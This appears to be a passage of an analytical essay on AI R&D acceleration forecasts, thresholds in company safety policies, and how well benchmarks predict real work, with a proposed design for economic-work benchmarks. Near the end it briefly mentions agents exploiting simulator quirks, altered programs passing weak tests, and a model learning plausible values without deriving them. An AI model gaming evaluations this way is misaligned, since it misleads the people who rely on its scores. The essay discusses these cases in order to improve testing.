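Five days later the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of them about AI's progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027.

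METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches METR's numbers, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is an increase of about 0.7. Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of extending the new trend.

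| Method | Main input | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 | METR's acceleration estimate | February 2027 |
| Trend in research taste (judgement about which ideas to pursue) | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Benchmark index and uplift estimates | July or December 2027 |
| Share of research tasks automated | Anthropic's internal data | Late 2027 |
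| Trend in labour uplift | Employees' own reports | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the low end of what METR found unsurprising, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI timelines, had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026, according to Mowshowitz, so a factor of 1.24 would hardly justify moving a forecast by years.

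Mowshowitz shares much of the group's alarm but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Others found the evidence too thin to judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra is much more worried but agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

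### Thresholds in company safety policies

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI development. Benchmarks used to be a convenient way to show that a model was well below such a threshold, since a model that fails the tests probably can't do the research. This argument no longer works once models pass. In a thread that wunan quoted on LessWrong, a commentator noted that Anthropic had described all its tests of AI research ability as nearly saturated. Anthropic has also written that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside companies.

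Anthropic surveyed employees about their use of the model for its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In METR's view, the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

In August, Anthropic publicly stated that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The descriptions "not yet by a factor of 2" and "roughly 2" were therefore based on almost the same data.

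METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration in AI development overall.

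On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A benchmark trend can support the claim about the rate of progress, but the expectations for future models are a forecast and rest on the same assumptions as any other extrapolation. Relying on a forecast is reasonable for a safety policy, because by the time a company has proof, the model it wanted to prepare for may already exist.

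OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create for this kind of monitoring, can indicate whether a model is nearing that level, though contamination can make it seem closer than it is.

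A model can solve isolated coding tasks and still contribute little to research, so even a perfect score on such tasks would not show that it had reached the High level. In *2027*, therandomarchivist reports that OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at this level in November 2026. OpenAI's data on the research tasks its agents complete unaided match the level's definition more closely than any coding score does.

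### The International AI Safety Report

Governments see the same trends in the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Its leaders published an early update in 2025 because an annual report could not keep pace with AI. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite the growth of the 50% time horizon in software and related research tasks from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. The horizon at least tripled in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about four and a half months or less.

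Bengio and colleagues used this trend, alongside exam-style benchmarks, to argue that capabilities were still advancing quickly, but they did not use it to predict when any milestone would be reached. For the effects on society, they turned to other evidence. More than half of the professional developers in a Stack Overflow survey used AI tools regularly, but effects on the overall labour market were limited and productivity studies disagreed. On realistic workplace tests such as simulated customer service, AI succeeded less than 40% of the time. A minister who saw only the time-horizon figure might have expected much larger effects on employment by then.

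## How well do benchmark scores predict results in real work?

Benchmark trends are a reason to expect large effects on employment only if high scores predict useful work. The most direct test is to time people at their own jobs with and without AI. METR ran such a trial in early 2025, when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, according to METR (2026). The programmers in the trial nevertheless worked more slowly with AI than without it.

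### METR's developer trials

The trial involved 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to their large open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks that needed doing anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for the easier tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

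Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval ran from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain. But the programmers were clearly wrong about their speed, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask employees how much faster AI makes them.

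The slowdown is consistent with the SWE-bench scores. SWE-bench records whether a model's code passes certain tests, while METR's trial recorded how long a person took to finish the work, including time spent writing requests, waiting for answers and checking them. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent some of that time on code they threw away. They also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, whereas people new to a project might have saved time.

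A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that its results, unlike those of the first trial, suggested AI saved time. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these data alone don't rule out that AI made no difference.

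The second trial also had a problem that more data would not have solved. Many programmers no longer wanted to take part, because they would have had to do some of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and saves nothing on the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer excludes from the trial three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial's estimate falls to 14%.

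METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Timing the work had become harder too, because some programmers now ran several agents at once and did other things while they waited. METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate, but considered the data too unreliable to estimate how much larger.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

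In March 2026 METR published a study of code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. METR asked four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest whether they would merge the code into their projects. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

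Maintainers don't always agree with earlier decisions, so METR also showed them 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% received a score of 50%. This correction reduced the average gap between the models' pass rates on the benchmark's tests and their acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to 24.

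Together, these two gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on somewhat more than half of the tasks, and that the maintainers would have merged its patches on between a fifth and a quarter of them, or about a third after the correction. The 68% figure comes from only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's intervals leave out. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%, so its size is uncertain, but the correction is unlikely to have created it.

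Some of the rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, or broke something else, even though they had passed every test. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted barely more of Claude Opus 4's patches than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of Opus 4's failures were only about style. This kind of progress raises a model's benchmark score before it raises the number of patches a project can use.

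METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, to see whether the tests rejected good work. The maintainers found valid patches for only one of the 27 tasks covered. That share is lower than in OpenAI's audit, which found unfair tests in at least 16% of the benchmark, but with a sample of only 27 tasks, the true share could be that high.

The study's main limitation is that each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human contributor can answer a maintainer's objections and resubmit the patch. METR therefore does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, and expects better instructions would have solved many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on every change.

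It is unclear whether the gap between pass rates and acceptance rates is growing. Pass rates rose faster by 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the gap narrowed. These results are not strong evidence about the agents of late 2026, but even those agents earned only about half of the available credit on FrontierCode, which applies maintainers' criteria.

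Evidence from the code that programmers merge with AI's help is more favourable. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 merged changes to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce each change. On a small but growing share of the days that contributors worked, the day's changes would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours.

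That would be impossible without AI, unless the estimates are too high or people sometimes merge several days' work at once. However, agents and the people directing them produced the code together, so we can't tell from it what the agents would have achieved alone. The contributors to Codex are also atypical, since many of them presumably use the tool they are building.

### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

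In September 2026, OpenAI published data on the tasks its researchers give to agents. An AI classifier judged from the records whether the agent had succeeded at each task. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

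OpenAI's November figures, which use an updated method, count only tasks that agents completed without such help. OpenAI estimated that the success rate rose from March to October, from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates for 1 August to 18 October. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them, and 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates for broader categories, including 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

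This order is surprising because coding is where benchmark results are most impressive. One explanation is that OpenAI's infrastructure is large, specialised and unlike anything in a public benchmark. How success was judged may also matter, since an AI classifier can rate a summary with a subtle mistake as complete, whereas faulty code often fails visibly. The communication tasks may also have been shorter.

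Leaving out uncertain cases can change such results considerably. The actual number of uncertain cases is unknown, so the following example, based on the September method, uses invented numbers. If agents attempt 100 tasks and the classifier counts 40 successes, 47 failures and 13 uncertain outcomes, the success rate is 46% without the uncertain cases, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 53%.

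The rise since March also doesn't isolate improvements in the models. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated to agents. If they learned to choose tasks that agents handle well, the success rate would have risen even with the same models. But if they began delegating harder tasks of the same length, the figures would understate the improvement.

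OpenAI's researchers evidently value the agents despite their many failures. In a survey, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff to keep the agents for three months. The trades were hypothetical, and people had misjudged the value of AI in METR's first trial. But agents that fail on half of their tasks can still be very useful if researchers can start them with little effort and notice the failures quickly. Failures are not always noticed quickly, since work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of time to correct, according to TechRadar.

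### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to argue that benchmark charts greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. The figure for Google is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published for a single period.

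Naam compared these figures with estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon. The estimates were 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one, so they must have been about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's.

Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled people who were new to the code. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. At ten times faster, the nine-hour estimate corresponds to less than an hour of an expert's time, and the gap shrinks to a factor of about three for OpenAI and four for Google. If experts are only three times faster, a gap of 11 to 14 times remains. This correction also applies only if OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know its code, and OpenAI describes the estimates only as the time a human would take.

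Even if this fully explained the gap, Naam would still have a point. A research manager who reads "nine hours" would naturally think of nine hours of a colleague's work and be wrong by a factor of ten.

Another objection is that busy researchers give agents vague or impossible requests, while METR's tasks come with full instructions. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for this and for faults in the agents' tools, and reports that the remaining uncertainty hardly changes the conclusions. Adjusting for vague requests makes sense when measuring a model's ability, but a company that wants to know how much work it can delegate has to count them, because its staff will keep making them.

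The comparison also combines results from very different methods. METR scores fixed tasks automatically, whereas an AI classifier judges OpenAI's tasks, which change from month to month. The nine-hour figure is an extrapolation. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR had already found gaps between fields larger than the 33-fold gap between tidy software tasks and daily work at OpenAI. METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Naam's figures are therefore strong evidence against treating the chart as a measure of work in general, but much weaker evidence against treating it as a measure of performance on METR's own tasks.

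Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. How fast the gap widens depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success threshold. METR's formula gives rough horizons from the two success rates OpenAI published for each month, if we use 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the task lengths for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
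|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, so performance on real work would still be slowly falling behind. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Agents were apparently getting much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

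The 80% figures are rough, because they lie far below the range of the data and two points are too few to test the shape of the curve. The close match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly a coincidence, since Naam's figure includes an upward adjustment.

The size of the gap also depends on the success threshold. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon (16 hours compared with four). If that ratio holds for newer models, the extrapolated nine hours at 80% correspond to about 35 hours at 50%. That is about 16 times OpenAI's implied figure of 2 hours 13 minutes, so the gap at 50% is about half as large as Naam's.

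### Equal on an index, unequal at work

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (17 November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks drawn from the work of Epoch's own employees. Epoch graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

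Two models can tie on an index and still differ by 17 points in real work, because strength in mathematics can make up for weakness elsewhere in the index score. Epoch AI's tasks required abilities that most benchmarks test only a little. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. Mowshowitz describes a similar weakness in Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

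None of the work was fully good enough, so the averages of 65% and 82% are not pass rates. A draft that scores 82% may still save an employee time, or it may take so long to correct that it saves none. The result also depends on the kind of work. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level when they analysed a data centre.

Epoch AI's staff are one group of researchers with their own idea of good work, so another employer might rank the two models differently. But their test shows that a company can't safely choose between similarly ranked models without trying them on its own tasks. Leaving the judging to AI would also be risky, because the models in the test preferred their own output to better human work.

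### Adoption and profits

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many people use AI at work, but only a minority of companies report that it affects their profits. A quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

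Profits depend on what a system can do, how many companies use it, for what share of their work, and at what cost. Suppose a quarter of businesses, all the same size, use AI, and it halves the time they spend on tasks that take up 10% of their working hours. Those businesses save 5% of their hours, so the average saving across all businesses is 1.25%. Even if the system had a perfect score on those tasks, its effect would be hard to see in national statistics.

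Businesses also have good reasons to wait before handing work to AI. Faster, Please! argues that a new record on METR's chart won't by itself persuade them to do so, because they have to trust the results. A company that doesn't yet know how often a system fails has to check everything, and earlier calculations with GDPval showed that checking can use up most of the saving. The company may also have to reorganise its work. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories took about four decades to gain much productivity from electric power, partly because they first had to change their buildings and rearrange their machines.

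Profits can stay flat even where AI saves time. If competing law firms all prepare contracts faster, they may have to lower their prices, which passes the benefit to their clients. Some of the savings go to AI companies. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, and few other employers could justify spending that much.

The best published score on the Remote Labor Index has more than doubled since McKinsey published its survey in August. Companies can't have based their 2026 budgets on the systems behind that increase, because those systems did not exist yet.

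Slow economic effects are evidence against stronger claims, such as the claim that AI can already do 41% of all remote work at acceptable quality and much lower cost. If it could, some companies would have a strong incentive to use it that way, and their competitors would notice. Each year without large economic effects would make the claim less believable, but it would not show that judges were wrong to accept the AI's work on 99 of the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

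## How could a better benchmark of economic work be built?

Benchmark builders have mostly tested the work that is easiest to test. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched the tasks of 43 agent benchmarks to O*NET, a US government database of what people do in each occupation. Computing and mathematics dominated, though they account for only 7.6% of US employment. Management, where 88% of the work is digital, made up only 1.4% of the tasks, and legal work, where 70% is digital, made up 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this imbalance to builders favouring work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check.

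### Why software is easier to test than other work

A program can check another program quickly and cheaply, and GitHub's public record of past fixes supplied SWE-bench with thousands of tasks. Mistakes are harmless because the agent works on a copy of the code, which the evaluator can delete before the next attempt. Few occupations outside software combine these advantages. The arithmetic in a balance sheet is easy to check, for example, but most companies' working files are private.

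In other work, experts often apply standards that they have never written down and don't entirely share. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, collected financial models that different analysts had built of the same company, then graded each model using another as the answer key. In the median comparison, only a third of the figures agreed within the usual tolerances, so a benchmark that used one analyst's figures as the key would fail most analysts. Analysts agreed 66% of the time on the risk-free interest rate, which they can look up, but only 13% of the time on the company's cost of capital, which takes judgement. In 14 comparisons of models built from the same year's accounts, the two share prices were never within 10% of each other.

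Clients also change their minds, and employees know things about their firm that no task description contains, such as which of two price lists is current. Professionals may be liable for their work. A benchmark can't make a model liable, but it can test whether the model leaves the records a person would need before signing off on the work. Today's benchmarks rarely test this. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a GDPval task that asks for a tool to assess the risk of applicants for government grants. In practice, somebody would have to approve and archive such a tool, but the task ends when the model delivers the document.

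The results of some work appear only after months. A shop's stock purchase may look sensible until the season ends, and by then prices and competitors have changed. Evaluators can use old cases with known outcomes, but a model's training data may include those outcomes.

Existing benchmarks mostly leave out physical work. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigned 452 public benchmarks, some of them variants of one another, to O*NET's 41 general work activities. Seventeen activities, all physical or managerial, had no benchmark. The benchmarks assigned to the other 24 often don't test the activity itself. For example, "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks, but most are versions of exam-style question sets.

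### Where to get the tasks

Occupational statistics cover the whole economy, including work that firms never outsource. But O*NET describes tasks in a few words, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries", so experts have to invent the details, as they did for GDPval.

Freelance markets supply real requests with real prices, but only for work that clients are willing to give to strangers. *UpBench* (2025) contains 322 paid jobs from Upwork, all of them fairly simple and well defined. The Remote Labor Index has much larger projects but leaves out teamwork.

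Firms' records are the most realistic source of tasks, because they can include feedback, corrections and unfinished versions. Lu and colleagues licensed 1,001 valuation workbooks that analysts had made for commercial work. The drawback is confidentiality, since firms that share their files may be unusual, and Brand and Burnham point out that removing private information tends to make the data simpler. A sensible compromise would be to set the number of tasks of each type using occupational statistics and take the tasks themselves from firms' records.

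The builders should choose tasks at random within each type, to avoid the bias towards hard tasks in APEX-Agents. *JobBench* (2026) instead considers which work people would like to hand over. This suits a company that wants to help its staff, but readers can learn little from the score about the economy as a whole.

The tasks also need weights. Suppose an accounting firm spends 60 hours on bookkeeping at $30 an hour and 20 hours on tax advice at $120 an hour. AI succeeds on 90% of the bookkeeping and 30% of the advice. Weighting the tasks by hours gives a score of 75%, and weighting them by total wages gives 56%. If the bookkeeping is worth $2,500 to clients and the advice saves them $20,000, weighting by value gives 37%. Hours are the best choice for questions about employment, and wages for questions about labour costs. Value is closest to what clients care about but the hardest to measure.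 A benchmark could publish all three scores, since calculating them requires no further tests.

### How much of the job has been tested?

Suppose the tested tasks fill half of an occupation's working hours, and AI succeeds on 80% of them, weighted by hours. It then succeeds on 40% of all hours if it fails everything untested, and on 90% if it can do everything untested. In general, with coverage c and success rate s,

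cs ≤ success across all hours ≤ cs + (1 − c).

The width of this range is 1 − c, so a higher score doesn't narrow it. Only testing more of the job does.

| Share of hours tested | 80% success on tested tasks | 95% success on tested tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% to 95% | 24% to 99% |
| 50% | 40% to 90% | 48% to 98% |
| 75% | 60% to 85% | 71% to 96% |

A benchmark may test only a small part of a job. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) gives AI a score of 0.89 on 145 test items for regulatory affairs specialists, but the items cover 4 of the 13 relevant work activities. If each activity took equal time and the score were a success rate, AI could succeed on anything from 27% to 97% of the job, depending on how it did on the nine untested activities.

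Evidence about the untested half can narrow the range. If small trials showed that AI succeeds on at most half of the untested work, the upper limit in the first example would fall from 90% to 65%. Assuming that AI does equally well on both halves would usually be wrong, because benchmark builders tend to leave out tasks that are hard to specify or check, and AI may be weaker at those tasks.

Coverage figures also depend on how researchers count. Wang and colleagues found that benchmarks covered 85% of O*NET's 41 general work activities, while *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* found 59%. The two studies used different benchmarks and methods of assigning them to activities. Wang and colleagues counted an activity as covered if a single task involved it, so their figure doesn't measure the share of working hours covered.

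### One request or a whole project?

One-off requests can't show whether an agent keeps its work consistent when the facts change, though they are cheap to run and make results easy to compare because every model gets the same ones. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this consistency with 11 projects in fields such as auditing, law and interior design, reconstructed from real records with 13 experts. The projects have 150 subtasks, and 64% of the input files arrive after the start. Simulated clients comment on what the agent has submitted, and the agent has to build on its own earlier files, including any mistakes in them.

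The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 79.8 out of 100 on the subtasks but only 65.0 on the final packages. Final scores were lower in 69 of the 77 combinations of system and project. In one financial project, an agent recorded a client's correction to a payment in its change notes but left the old amount in the schedule used for further calculations. Such lapses may not explain the whole drop, because the final packages also had to meet criteria that the subtasks did not.

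Other benchmarks make the instructions or the agent's environment less stable. Each role in *π-Bench* (2026) has 20 linked sessions that start with a vague request, and preferences from one session can matter in a later one. In *ClawMark* (2026), the environment changes between simulated working days, whatever the agent does. Fixed rules check the results, so the test is still fairly repeatable. The best score with partial credit was 75.8, but no model fully completed more than 20% of the tasks.

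Builders also have to choose between giving the model clean or cluttered folders of files. Clean folders test whether a model can do the task once it has the right information, while cluttered ones also test whether it can find that information. Brand and Burnham consider clean files fairly realistic for freelance projects, which come with little background, but not for office work. Running the same tasks with both kinds of folder would show how much the clutter lowers scores.

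### Can an AI model play the client?

Simulated clients are usually AI models, and they are easier to work with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of these models with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, and those examined as judges often rated the agent more favourably than people did. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate on retail customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones.

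Evaluators could use simulated clients for most tests and correct the score with a smaller test with human clients, but that smaller test would still need many tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on 34 of 50 tasks with simulated clients and on 30 of the same tasks with people, and that the outcome differs on ten tasks. The correction would lower the score by 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. With 200 tasks and the same proportions, the margin would still be about 6 points.

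Controlling the conditions of a test leaves out part of the job even when the simulated client behaves well. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), agents build customer-service systems for a simulated client. Every rule the agents need is in a document or known to the client, and the benchmark's developers checked that the documents don't contradict each other. This makes grading possible, but the developers acknowledge that they don't measure whether agents notice gaps in the instructions, which is part of the job. Costs also limited the developers to one attempt per task.

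### Live businesses

A live business test removes the simulation. Andon Labs, which runs such tests, put an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office and moved on to AI-run stores and cafes within a year, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). People quickly manipulated the agent in another Andon vending machine trial, at The Wall Street Journal, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). A cooperative simulated customer would probably not have exposed this weakness.

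But a single shop is a poor basis for ranking models, because nobody can rerun the same season with another model. Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) add in *Business Arena* that mistakes in a live business waste money and can mislead customers or break the law. They therefore built a simulated trading company with products and supplier offers from the wholesale site Alibaba.com. The agent buys stock, sets prices and obtains permits while competitors react, and its score is its final wealth. This score reflects the delayed results of the agent's decisions without anyone having to judge each purchase.

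Average final wealth ranged from $20,856 to $188,488 across 15 models, and 51% of runs lost money. The best strategy designed by human experts earned more than twice as much as the best model, though the experts may have had an advantage if they knew how the simulation worked. Pan and colleagues also tested whether agents could do well by neglecting parts of the business or exploiting quirks of the simulator. Designers of any simulated economy need to rule out both.

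No single benchmark format is realistic, cheap and repeatable at once. The best use of a limited budget is probably to rank models with many short tasks, test their consistency with a smaller number of long projects, and run a handful of live trials to find out what the short tasks and long projects missed.

### Grading work without one right answer

Lu and colleagues' benchmark, GAUGE, uses different graders for different parts of a financial model. A program checks whatever has a definite answer, such as whether the balance sheet balances. An AI judge assesses qualities such as the reasoning behind a forecast. For some figures that depend on judgement, the agent gets credit if its value is within a range that professionals use. For example, the range for the cost of capital starts from the original analyst's figure, widened by 3.74 percentage points because analysts often differ by that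 much. It excludes values that would be unusual in the industry.

Accepting a range of answers is fairer than accepting only one, but an agent can land within the range by choosing a conventional figure without analysing the company. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on examples from the benchmark, the model learned which values are plausible more readily than how to derive them.

Some errors should also limit the total score, however good the rest of the work is. One workbook passed 96% of its checks, but its balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years. GAUGE caps the score for such work at 40, while simple averaging would have given 60. A similar cap could reflect liability in other fields, for instance when a contract omits a clause the client asked for.

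Builders then need to test the graders against experts. The raw rate of agreement can mislead, so a better measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 if two graders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. On DeliverBench, experts and the AI judge agreed on 93.3% of 478 decisions. If both accepted 70% of the criteria, they would agree 58% of the time by chance, so the corrected figure is 0.84. The same correction brings the 94.4% agreement between the Remote Labor Index's human judges close to 0, because they rejected almost everything.

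The experts on DeliverBench checked the work of only one system, on three projects. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge agreed with people about older models but gave newer ones scores that were far too high, so builders should compare an AI judge's scores with people's again whenever a much stronger model appears.

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside people's scores on the same tasks. Lu and colleagues tested 55 people under GAUGE's rules. Senior analysts averaged 88.3, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2. Claude Fable 5, the best of 24 AI agents in July 2026, scored 53.4, between the students and the junior analysts. A benchmark that compares a model with one professional per task, as GDPval does, can't place the model on such a scale. Human scores also show what top score is realistic, which matters where experts disagree.

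### Private tasks, renewal and audits

Private tasks protect against contamination, but outsiders can't check them for faults. Builders can partly solve this by publishing a random sample of tasks at launch and the rest when they retire them. This requires a supply of replacement tasks. GAUGE has 196 tasks and about 600 unused workbooks for future ones. Each new version should keep some private tasks from the last, so that builders can tell whether a change in the score comes from the models or the tasks.

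Tasks that depend on the web also need renewal because their sources can disappear. By February 2026, Brand and Burnham had found two of GDPval's 220 public tasks whose sources were no longer accessible. Saved copies of the pages would prevent this and give every model the same information.

The audits of SWE-bench came long after developers began quoting its scores. Benchmark builders can easily audit their tests before release by submitting deliberately wrong work. Hua and colleagues did this with a task from Mercor's software benchmark APEX-SWE that requires the agent to upload a list of users. One altered program uploaded five invented users, another uploaded only the first row, and a third scrambled every e-mail address. All three passed all six tests. A single additional check caught them without rejecting the correct solution.

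Hua and colleagues then read the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 13 of them, an agent could alter data from the source and still pass. They propose finding such gaps with a one-page record of what work a benchmark represents and under what conditions, what the next person needs to receive, and which of those needs the grader checks. If the task requires something that the grader doesn't check, the builders should add a check or claim less. If only the wider job requires it, as with the approval of the grant tool, the score doesn't need to change, but it doesn't show that AI can do the wider job.

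### Reporting cost and uncertainty

Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.3 points on DeliverBench, but it took 10.5 hours per project instead of 2.1 and used 3.4 times as many tokens. With only 11 projects and one reported result for each, the 1.3-point lead is no evidence that Opus's work is better, but the fivefold difference in time is much harder to dismiss.

The philosopher Toby Ord warns that METR's chart could mislead if the cost of running agents grows faster than their time horizons, because some of the progress would come from spending more. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what it would cost to pay people, and that this share hasn't risen. The cost of running models is therefore a weak objection to automating METR's tasks, though employers also have to pay to have the work checked.

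In a note comparing ways to report results, METR (2026) writes that a single score at one budget is enough if further spending barely raises the score. Otherwise, evaluators should show how the score rises with spending, and ideally also how people's scores rise with spending.

### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026) proposed a measure based on this idea in July. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. The agent achieves more than people would on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure suits tasks where results can improve by different amounts, which a pass-or-fail score would hide.

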